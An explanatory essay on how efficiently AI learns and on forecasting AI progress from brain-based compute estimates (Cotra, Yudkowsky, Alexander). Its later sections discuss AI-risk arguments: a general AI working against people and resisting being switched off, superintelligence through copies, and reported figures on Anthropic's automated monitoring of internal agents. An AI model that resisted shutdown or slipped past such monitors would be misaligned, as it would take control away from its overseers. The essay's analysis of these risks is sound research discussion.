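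BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". EWoK tests everyday knowledge in a similar way. In another test, the model gives the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". Other tests measure how closely a model resembles people, for example whether it learns words in the same order as children.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports these average scores on the language tests, excluding the tests of how closely models resemble people.

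| | Strict (100 million words) | Strict-Small (10 million words) |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of the 2024 winner | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Best new competition entry | 58.4 | 58.3 |

No new entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's method. Training that method on ten times as much text raised its score by less than six points, although the Strict version was also about four times as large.

Some of the models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on far more text. But they did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes answering questions about a passage. One of the prizewinning papers found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the normal rules of conversation.

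The organizers plan to present the 2026 results at a workshop in Budapest in late October. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives an early view of the leaderboard, where its two best models ranked sixth and seventh out of 55. One of them had the top EWoK score in the Strict track, 59.5%, where guessing would score about 50%. The other showed no reliable match with the order in which children learn words, and the official baseline model tended to learn early the words that children learn late.

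Models can also make mistakes that children rarely make. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child moves the main verb to the front and asks, "is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner that moves the first "is" would say, "is the dog that barking is hungry?" *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained models on 8.5 million words of speech to children, a little less than the 10 million or more that American children hear by age three. It found that the models preferred rules based on word order, such as moving the first "is".

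BabyLM has also tried pictures and conversation. Gul and colleagues report that no entry with images beat the organizers' own models, and that entries that learned from a teacher model did no better than those trained only on text. This is weak evidence that pictures don't help. Charpentier and colleagues think the image track's setup may have held its models back, and training on captioned photographs is very different from handling objects, as children do.

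Entrants in 2026 can still use a teacher. The words it gives the student count toward the limit, but the text the teacher learned from doesn't. The student could therefore gain knowledge from a much larger body of text, though children also learn from adults who have heard and read far more than they have.

### Using computation in place of text

Frank pointed out in 2023 that AI researchers had not made learning from less data a priority, because adding more data worked. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) instead considers a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Its method trains several larger models separately, each with many passes over the same text and a penalty that discourages memorizing, and then combines them.

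It estimates that at 200 million tokens this approach could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. On mathematical text, the approach needed 17.5 times less. A single model trained to imitate the combined models kept 83% of the benefit of combining them, at an eighth of their total size. Even if V4-Pro needed 5.17 times less text, it would still use 6.4 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 for each word a five-year-old in a talkative family has heard.

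Some programs need far less data because they learn only one kind of task. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, starts with random parameters and trains only on the grid puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. A blog post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. Its developer reports a score of 44% on the public set. ARC Prize independently tested another small model, HRM, and reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that it solved 32% of the semi-private puzzles.

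These programs show that a machine can learn something useful from very little data without pretraining. Like AlexNot, they also contain a lot of their designers' knowledge. The network in the blog post has a built-in way of representing positions on a grid, and its score falls to 24% without it. Its developer also rotated and recolored the puzzles to make more examples.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

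A trained model can learn a new task from examples in its *prompt*, the text a user gives it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "the sea" with "la mer", "oysters" with "huître" and "the window" with "la fenêtre", and ends with "cheese". The model should answer "fromage", although nobody has mentioned French or translation.

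The model's parameters don't change when it learns from examples in its prompt. It predicts each token from all the earlier text, so the examples affect the answer just as the first half of a sentence affects the second. Using repeated patterns improves prediction during pretraining, so training strengthens this ability. The model can't use the examples in the next conversation unless the user gives them again.

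Language models need a lot of text before they can learn from examples in a prompt. BabyLM's organizers wanted to test models this way, but found that 100 million words of training text weren't enough for it to work reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the requirement for the underlying mechanism at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank notes, by contrast, that even a child who hears little language can learn a new board game at school.

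The French example is also easy, because the model already knew the word "fromage" and only had to work out that the user wanted it. Invented material is a better test of learning. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on artificial languages that had been used in experiments on people. Both models learned one kind of word-order grammar much as people do. On patterns where the right form depends on context, people gradually worked out more complex rules, while both models used strategies that broke down more easily. With invented word endings, the reasoning model o3-mini resembled people, but the other model didn't.

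*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave people and models the same alchemy game, in which players chose their own goals and had to find a recipe for each. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people on average during learning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower. On later tests of what they had learned, most of the models scored below people, who averaged 0.64 on familiar kinds of problems and 0.15 on unfamiliar ones.

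So the ranking can depend on whether the tester scores the practice or the test. People, unlike the models, tended to find a recipe for each goal and then rehearse them all. Claude did much better when the task had the same structure but more meaningful content, which suggests it was relying on what it already knew. These models were from 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people in ARC-AGI-3's games.

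### How far the claim holds

BabyLM is the best argument that machines learn inefficiently, because it limits their training text to about as much language as a person encounters. Models in the Strict track are trained on more words than any five-year-old is likely to have heard. They learn grammar well, but they do little better than guessing on tests of everyday knowledge and can't reliably learn from a prompt. Evolution may explain why children do better, but if it gave them a better way of learning, they still learn more efficiently from the words they hear.

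Machines compare best with humans when the comparison starts after pretraining. A pretrained model can learn some new tasks from a handful of examples about as well as an adult, who has had 20 years or more of practice at learning. It would be unfair to count the model's pretraining but not the adult's upbringing. The fivefold saving at 200 million tokens also suggests that some of the wasted data is due to methods developers chose when text was plentiful.

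With current methods, training a competent language model from scratch takes far more text than a child needs to learn a language. There is much weaker evidence that a model, once trained, is generally slow to learn new tasks. That claim is doubtful because results vary with the task and the model.

Which stage to count depends on the purpose, as with training energy. A developer building a model for a language with only 10 million written words can't get more text, so inefficient pretraining is a serious obstacle. An office that wants an existing model to learn its filing system only needs to know how many examples that will take.

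## Using efficiency to forecast AI progress

Some forecasters use the resources the brain consumes to predict when machines will match people. They estimate how much computation a machine would need and how quickly developers are approaching that amount.

### From a resource gap to a date

Developers close the gap by getting more computation, either by spending more money or by buying cheaper chips, and by finding algorithms that get the same result from less computation. Forecasters multiply the amount of computation by the efficiency of the algorithms to get *effective compute*. If a developer has three times as much computation as last year, and new algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

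Years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose a machine needs a million times today's effective compute. Developers would reach that level in 12.6 years if effective compute tripled every year, or in six years if it grew tenfold every year.

An error in the requirement matters less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds every year. If the machine actually needs ten million times today's amount, the wait grows by only about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

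### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she asked when a developer could afford to train a *transformative model*. She meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

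Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the brain and its evolution as reference points, or *anchors*. Each anchor provides an estimate of how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms. The table gives total operations (FLOP), not operations per second.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
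| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks of 1,000 seconds to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network that computes as much as a brain but has only one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
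| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough, would do about 10^24 operations in 32 years. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. She raised it partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used enough computation for a transformative model.

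For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each did about as much computation, on average, as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total for their computation is ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

The neural-network anchors have most of the weight. They start from how much a brain computes in a *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, then indicate how many pieces of data a network of that size needs. Each piece lasts one *horizon*, the amount of experience it takes to find out whether a small change to the network has helped. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and trains on 10^13 pieces of data, each lasting 1,000 subjective seconds, needs 10^32 FLOP in total.

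A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a research program might have to wait months. Cotra considered the length of this wait, called the horizon, her largest source of uncertainty. Moving from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the compute required for training by 100,000.

She then estimated when developers could afford these amounts.

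- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

At these combined rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so each tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, or about four years once spending reaches its cap.

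The result was roughly an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists two other medians from her report, 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones. The method could therefore produce dates 50 years apart even if brains were accepted as the right starting point.

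### Whether the brain's figures can fix a date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that they were not. He thought brains and machines use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He compared the method to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That inference looks absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He argued that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

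He also pointed to an earlier forecast that failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it around 2010, making human-level AI possible. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew how to use that much computation to create a mind.

For Yudkowsky, the date depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available
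2. how much researchers know about building minds
3. how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph growth in computation, but not the arrival of new ideas. Cotra's forecast did include a rate of algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubted that new ideas steadily reduce the computation needed to get the same result. If they did, someone using 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, which reached professional level at Go a decade later, with 8 to 16 times more computation than AlphaGo used. He found that implausible because researchers in 2006 had barely begun to train networks with many layers.

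Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a more modest use of brain figures, which is to help set a rough latest date. If developers can afford an extremely wasteful method by some date, they will probably have found that method or a cheaper one by then. Cotra had made the same argument, so her report did allow for new kinds of AI.

Karnofsky also answered the comparison with energy. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more power and if there were no better measure. He considers computation a better measure because AI tends to improve with more of it.

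Yudkowsky replied to the bounding argument that nobody knew whether the wasteful method would work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far above its existing level. If so, the date when developers could afford a bigger model would not provide a bound.

The numbers seem relevant, as the bounding argument holds, because enough computation makes more methods possible. But that argument concerns a latest date, whereas Cotra offered 2050 as a rough median because she expected errors in both directions. Problems with data, testing or regulation could delay a model that developers could already afford to train, while a method that needs less computation could arrive early. The brain figures don't show that these errors are about the same size.

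### Revisions and results since 2020

Cotra soon moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader added there that she gave about a 15% chance by 2030. One of her main reasons was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since that could then speed up everything else. This change also made short horizons more plausible, because programmers often find out quickly whether their code works.

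Another change, however, pointed to a later date. Cotra had assumed that a network with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 250 times as much data. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla suggested that it should get 1,000 times as much. Readers of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) disagreed about how this affected the forecast. One pointed out that Chinchilla had found a way to train models with less compute, which ought to bring the date forward. That is true if the forecaster fixes the performance a model has to reach, but Cotra had fixed the model's size to match the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data.

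Another commenter worried that developers would run out of text, because her median model needed 22 trillion pieces of data and one estimate put the public supply at 3.2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek has since trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the writer Scott Alexander compared the forecast with actual events. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithms.

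| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Epoch AI's figure of 10.7 combines 3.0-fold algorithmic progress per year with 3.6-fold annual growth in actual computation. The 3.6 in the middle column is a different quantity, which already includes algorithmic progress. Over five years, the two rates of algorithmic progress increase efficiency about 4-fold and 243-fold.

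The difference greatly affects the forecast date. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. The next table starts from that figure and shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it grew threefold or tenfold every year.

| Anchor | Growth needed | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^5 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^9 | 2039 | 2029 |
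| Genome | 10^10 | 2041 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^11 | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^14 | 2049 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^18 | 2058 | 2038 |

The dates span 28 years with threefold growth and 13 with tenfold growth, so an error in the growth rate can matter as much as the choice of anchor. The table leaves out Cotra's cap on spending and her floor on prices, so the later dates are too early unless something else keeps growth going.

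At roughly the rate Epoch AI measured, developers passed the lifetime anchor in 2025. AI had not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did by then. This suggests that the anchor is too low, although training an affordable model and putting it to use takes time.

A fuller recalculation gives a similar result. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander concludes that one badly estimated number spoiled an otherwise sound forecast.

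That may be too generous, because the 2030 date is itself a forecast, and matching what many people now expect doesn't confirm it. One of Alexander's readers suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other numbers until the date looked reasonable again. We can't check this, but it would be possible in a model with so many uncertain inputs.

The evidence on Yudkowsky's objection is mixed. Alexander finds that no new kind of AI has replaced the one Cotra assumed, and that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 would look late, but he expected new methods to be the reason. His guess about a scaled-up GPT-3 is harder to judge, because besides making models bigger, developers trained them to reason before answering, which made far more difference on ARC-AGI-1 than size had.

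Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor turned out not to matter much. He thinks the most plausible requirement is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and using it alone barely changes Cotra's result. He rules out the "seconds" horizon because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This step is weaker because Cotra's horizon describes how much experience a model needs to learn from each piece of training data, and a model trained on short pieces may still be able to do long tasks.

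### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012, and found that the amount fell by a factor of 44 over that period.

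| Estimate | Time to halve the computation | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Commercial software for planning problems, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Six older areas of computing | 13 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI's estimate for 2020–2025 | About 8 months | 3.0-fold |

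Cotra chose a slower rate than her sources suggested. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a well-defined test such as image classification, but not at a transformative model. She also thought that a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible, but the rate should have been faster than her sources suggested.

Alexander explains that AlexNet's task had become easy. Once researchers have made the obvious improvements on a task, they have less left to gain than on a task at the limit of what models can do. He cites later research in which the rate varied tenfold with the task's difficulty. There were earlier hints of this. A commenter on Cotra's update noted that Hernandez and Brown had found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems, and that other researchers were already talking about a doubling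 every year.

Estimates also depend on whether they track the leading developers or the ones catching up. A company trying to match last year's best model knows that the result is possible, can copy published methods, and may be able to train on the better model's answers. The computation it has to do itself can then fall very quickly, but part of that reduction comes from work the leader has already done, much as a BabyLM student model can benefit from all of its teacher's training data. A forecaster who applied the followers' rate to the first transformative model would get a date that is too early.

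Using a single rate also hides this uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticized Cotra's model for using fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. With a range of possible rates, the model would have assigned a higher probability to earlier dates. Alexander says the actual model put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast below 10%.

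### Falling prices and the cost of the best results

Prices are easier to find than training records, but efficiency is hard to infer from them because they can fall for several reasons. Suppose the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score drops tenfold in a year. If chips became 1.3 times as cost-effective and competition made the seller halve its prices, better software can account for only about a 3.8-fold gain.

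Price comparisons also have to hold the score fixed. The o3 preview's larger run on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,560 a puzzle, and the version released four months later cost $0.50. The released version also solved far fewer puzzles, so the 9,000-fold drop in price isn't all a gain in efficiency.

The cost of a leading model's best run can rise while every older result gets cheaper to reproduce, because developers can use an efficiency gain to attempt something harder instead of saving money.

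Measuring the cost per completed task gives a third trend. Suppose the price per token falls by 80%, but a new model writes ten times as many tokens because it reasons at length. Each attempt then costs twice as much. If the share of attempts that succeed also doubles, the cost per completed task stays the same despite the lower token price.

Each of these trends is useful for a different forecast. Cotra's date depends on the cost of training a new model, so the price of using an existing model is only indirect evidence about that date. An employer predicting when a model will be cheaper than a worker needs the cost per completed task, including the cost of checking the work.

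### Whether inefficiency leaves room for rapid progress

If current AI is very inefficient, better software could improve it quickly without new chips. The brain achieves general intelligence with 20 watts and a childhood's worth of speech, while V4-Pro needed hundreds of thousands of times as many words. Yudkowsky thinks software could become much more efficient than the brain's, which he puts at less than 1% of the best possible efficiency. Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limits of its hardware doesn't directly contradict this estimate of its software.

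Room for improvement in efficiency doesn't show how fast machines will improve. The brain was just as efficient in 1988, but that didn't help Moravec's readers build a machine equivalent to it.

The argument for speed adds a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research finds better algorithms, which make it better at finding further improvements. Cotra gives a simple version in her 2022 update. If people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that made the work ten times as fast would cut that to about one year. Safety researchers worry about this because people would have much less time to notice and correct problems.

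Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling doubles the amount of research AI can do.

| Work needed for each new doubling | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
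| 3 times the last | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the first row, the doublings keep getting faster until something else limits them. In the last row, progress slows down even though the AI researchers keep improving. Diminishing returns can outweigh the feedback loop, so a loop alone isn't enough to predict an explosion.

The time needed for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up AI research. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update objected that this research depends on computation as well as labor, especially at the largest scale. Two of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques and a great deal of computation. Suppose a ten-month project consists of six months of thinking and programming and four months of running experiments. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast would shorten the project to 4.6 months,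 but the project would take at least four months however fast the AI was.

More efficient algorithms would loosen this limit, because the same chips could then run more experiments. AI might also choose experiments better than people do. But an idea that works in a small model doesn't always work in a large one, so developers would still need some large, expensive tests.

The threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI found doesn't show whether software could keep improving by itself. Developers made that gain while their computation was also growing 3.6-fold a year, and some of the new algorithms probably came from experiments that needed more computation than they had earlier. With a fixed supply of chips, the rate might have been lower. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to matter, so the growth up to 2025 is weak evidence of how strong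 the feedback loop will be.

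## Using the distinctions in arguments about AI risk

If AI improves faster than people can correct its mistakes, a lot depends on whether they could still stop a machine working against them. Yudkowsky argues that generality is what makes an opponent hard to stop.

### The tiger and the tank

One argument starts from the common remark that a tiger can eat you however clever you are. This is true if you are thrown into a pit with no warning, but with time to prepare, you can come back with a tank or poisoned meat. A tiger can chase prey that runs and wait under a tree for prey that climbs, but it can't work out what a tank is.

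Kasparov could similarly have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table, if the rules had allowed it. The kick would have taken almost no optimization power compared with Deep Blue's search for good moves. But Deep Blue could model only the chessboard, so it could not have foreseen or prevented the kick.

The argument has three premises:

1. A narrow system can't model or respond to events outside its domain.
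2. People who have time to prepare can therefore find a move outside that domain, often a cheap one, that stops it.
3. A general system can learn about the domain the move comes from and respond.

The conclusion is that a general system working against people is much harder to stop than an equally strong narrow one.

The second premise depends heavily on having enough time, because a narrow opponent can do enormous damage before anyone stops it. Smallpox is about as narrow as an opponent can be, and it could not overcome vaccination. But although Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, the World Health Organization didn't declare the disease eradicated until 1980, and it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

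Generality alone doesn't make an opponent unstoppable, either. A burglar can understand everything a police officer does, but the police still catch burglars because they have more people, better equipment and legal authority. People can't easily defend themselves against a general opponent by stepping outside its domain, but they can still win by having more power.

How quickly the opponent learns also matters. One that needs a thousand encounters with tanks before it understands them is almost as helpless as the tiger. Skill-acquisition efficiency is therefore more relevant to this argument than the number of tasks a system can already do. ARC-AGI-3's action count measures something like this efficiency, although learning a small grid game is very different from learning to resist people who want to switch the system off.

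In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guessed in the summer of 2025 that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. Models have improved a great deal since. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case for danger depends on whether AI will eventually have whatever allows people, but not chimpanzees, to build rockets and cities, rather than on whether a particular chatbot counts as general.

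### Narrow tools in human hands

Suppose a program can design poisons and do nothing else. It can't buy chemicals, and it won't resist deletion, which is outside its domain. Deleting it would therefore be an easy way to stop it. But if a murderer uses the program, the two together are as general as the murderer. The police then have to find the murderer and every copy of the program, and the murderer can anticipate what they will do.

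The tiger argument applies to machines that act for themselves, so it doesn't show that narrow systems are safe. A safety policy that covered only general systems would miss the poison program. The police do have some advantages in a case like this, because they have long experience investigating people and a murderer may fear prison.

### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether general ability has to belong to a single agent. He points out that organizations do things no individual could by dividing the work among specialists. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who would gain little by learning each other's jobs. He thinks AI could provide general ability in the same way, through what he calls *comprehensive AI services*.

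- Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document. It may need to know a lot about history and chemistry to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translation.
- A coordinating service matches each request to the services that can handle it. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, so that the system can pick the service closest to the task. A translation system from 2017 did something similar on a small scale. It sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which had learned to specialize without being told how.
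- If no existing service fits, other services design, build and test a new one.

The ability to build new services makes the whole collection general. It also weakens the defense that works against the tiger, because a move outside the domain of every existing service succeeds only until the collection develops a service for that domain. Drexler expects services to take longer to start on unfamiliar tasks, so such a move would at least gain time.

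No single goal directs all these abilities, which is the main difference from Yudkowsky's opponent. A translation service stops when it has finished the document, unlike the tiger, which keeps following its prey. People can also test each service separately and use competing services to check each other's work.

Drexler argues that customers want things done and have little practical reason to pay for an agent with open-ended goals of its own. He still expects someone to build AGI unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. He also accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and someone could deliberately build a system that tries to make as much money as possible.

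Evidence since 2019 for Drexler's view has been mixed. He doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would have any compelling advantage, but a single language model can now do many different kinds of work. He was more accurate in expecting developers to automate AI research step by step. His distinction is still useful, because a company could own an extremely general collection of AI systems, none of which pursues a goal beyond its current task. To judge the danger, we need to know what directs the system as well as how many things it can do.

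### Power without efficiency

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization leaves out how many resources a system has. He accepts that when two opponents are equally intelligent, the one with more resources usually wins. A wasteful system with enough resources can beat an efficient one with few. A system can also be efficient without being dangerous. AlexNot, for example, solves grid puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent.

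The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they have.

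Only the last requires thinking better, in the way people think better than other animals. The others can come from using more resources. In a made-up example, an agent finishes a task in ten hours using one unit of energy. Its owner then runs it ten times as fast, at ten times the power, or makes 10,000 copies that spend as much energy on exchanging messages as on the work.

| System | Tasks finished in 1,000 hours | Energy used | Tasks per unit of energy |
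|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| The same agent, ten times as fast | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 |

The copies are half as efficient as the single agent but 10,000 times as powerful. If the work could do harm, the least efficient of the three systems would be the most dangerous.

The example assumes that the copies have a million separate tasks. Extra minds help much less with a single task that is hard to divide. If ten people search the internet for the same fact, the fastest may find it only slightly sooner than one person would, but one person thinking and typing ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time. Large groups can also be slow to act because their members have to communicate.

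It isn't clear how much a larger group would speed up science. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organized, since researchers can read only a small share of what others publish. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One commenter who had worked on graphene said each of his experiments had been much harder than the one before. AI copies that could share memories might avoid the reading problem, but they would still face the harder experiments.

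According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This shows that a developer can multiply the amount of work its AI does without making any single copy more intelligent. Running that many agents doesn't make them a collective superintelligence, a term Bostrom reserves for a group that far outperforms every existing mind or organization across many very general domains. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any area of research it had measured, and the figure doesn't show how many of the agents were working together.

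Numbers on this scale also make human supervision difficult. Anthropic said an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones the monitors missed.

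Efficiency still affects risk, because it determines how much a system can do with the resources it has. If an agent becomes twice as efficient, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips. In 2019, Drexler thought that affordable, widely available hardware might already exceed the human brain's basic processing capacity. If so, sufficiently efficient software would let many people run very capable systems, and governments could no longer control those systems by watching a few large data centers.

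### Whether intelligence is just power

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then heads of state seem to be the most intelligent people alive. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that real power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make other people cooperate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give the wrong impression because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

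Dividing by resources works well when someone already holds office, because the powers of the office count as resources. A villager who persuades the neighbors to build a footbridge might score higher on this measure than a president who orders a new road.

The answer works less well for how the president got the office. A politician who starts with a few friends and ends up running a country has turned very few resources into a great many. If a tester counts resources at the start of the politician's career, the authority gained is an achievement and the score is enormous, but if the tester starts on inauguration day, the same authority counts as a resource the politician already had. The tester also has no unit for comparing a loyal ally with a sum of money, and an ally may be loyal only to that person.

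Luck complicates this further. Suppose 1,024 equally able politicians want the same office and chance decides who gets it. The winner's one-in-1,024 result counts as 10 bits of optimization power, though the winner is no more capable than the losers. To separate luck from ability, we would have to see the same people compete many times.

Patel uses the difference between intelligence and power to question a common picture of AI risk, in which one AI outthinks the world. Developers mostly train models to be good at valuable tasks such as programming, and that kind of ability doesn't give an individual much power. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is the more likely outcome.

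A commenter replied that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill, and that thousands of copies could cooperate on the same goals. Few people have both abilities, and no person can be copied, so Trevithick's fate is weak evidence about what such a system could do. But the commenter assumes that the copies would share goals that conflict with people's, and we can't infer that from their ability.

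Patel is right that being good at science doesn't automatically bring power. His alternative isn't very reassuring, though, since people could lose a great deal of control to automated companies that did better business. People might also give AI systems authority voluntarily, in which case the systems wouldn't need to outwit anyone to get it. Drexler expects competition to push people to let machines make fast decisions in markets and on battlefields. He thinks people have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because speed matters less and they have time to evaluate a machine's advice.

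### Another meaning of "efficient"

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if you can't systematically predict its errors there. Some writers on AI risk use "efficient" in this sense, which has little to do with resources. The entry distinguishes two kinds, epistemic and instrumental.

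- *Epistemic efficiency* means that you can't tell in advance which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.
- *Instrumental efficiency* means that you can't think of a better plan for achieving the agent's goals than the one it chooses.

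The prices of heavily traded stocks are a familiar example of epistemic efficiency. They can turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month. The closest example of instrumental efficiency is a modern chess program playing an ordinary person. If the program makes a move that looks foolish, the person should assume it is good. A grandmaster with hours to think might still find a real mistake, so the program is efficient relative to some people but not others.

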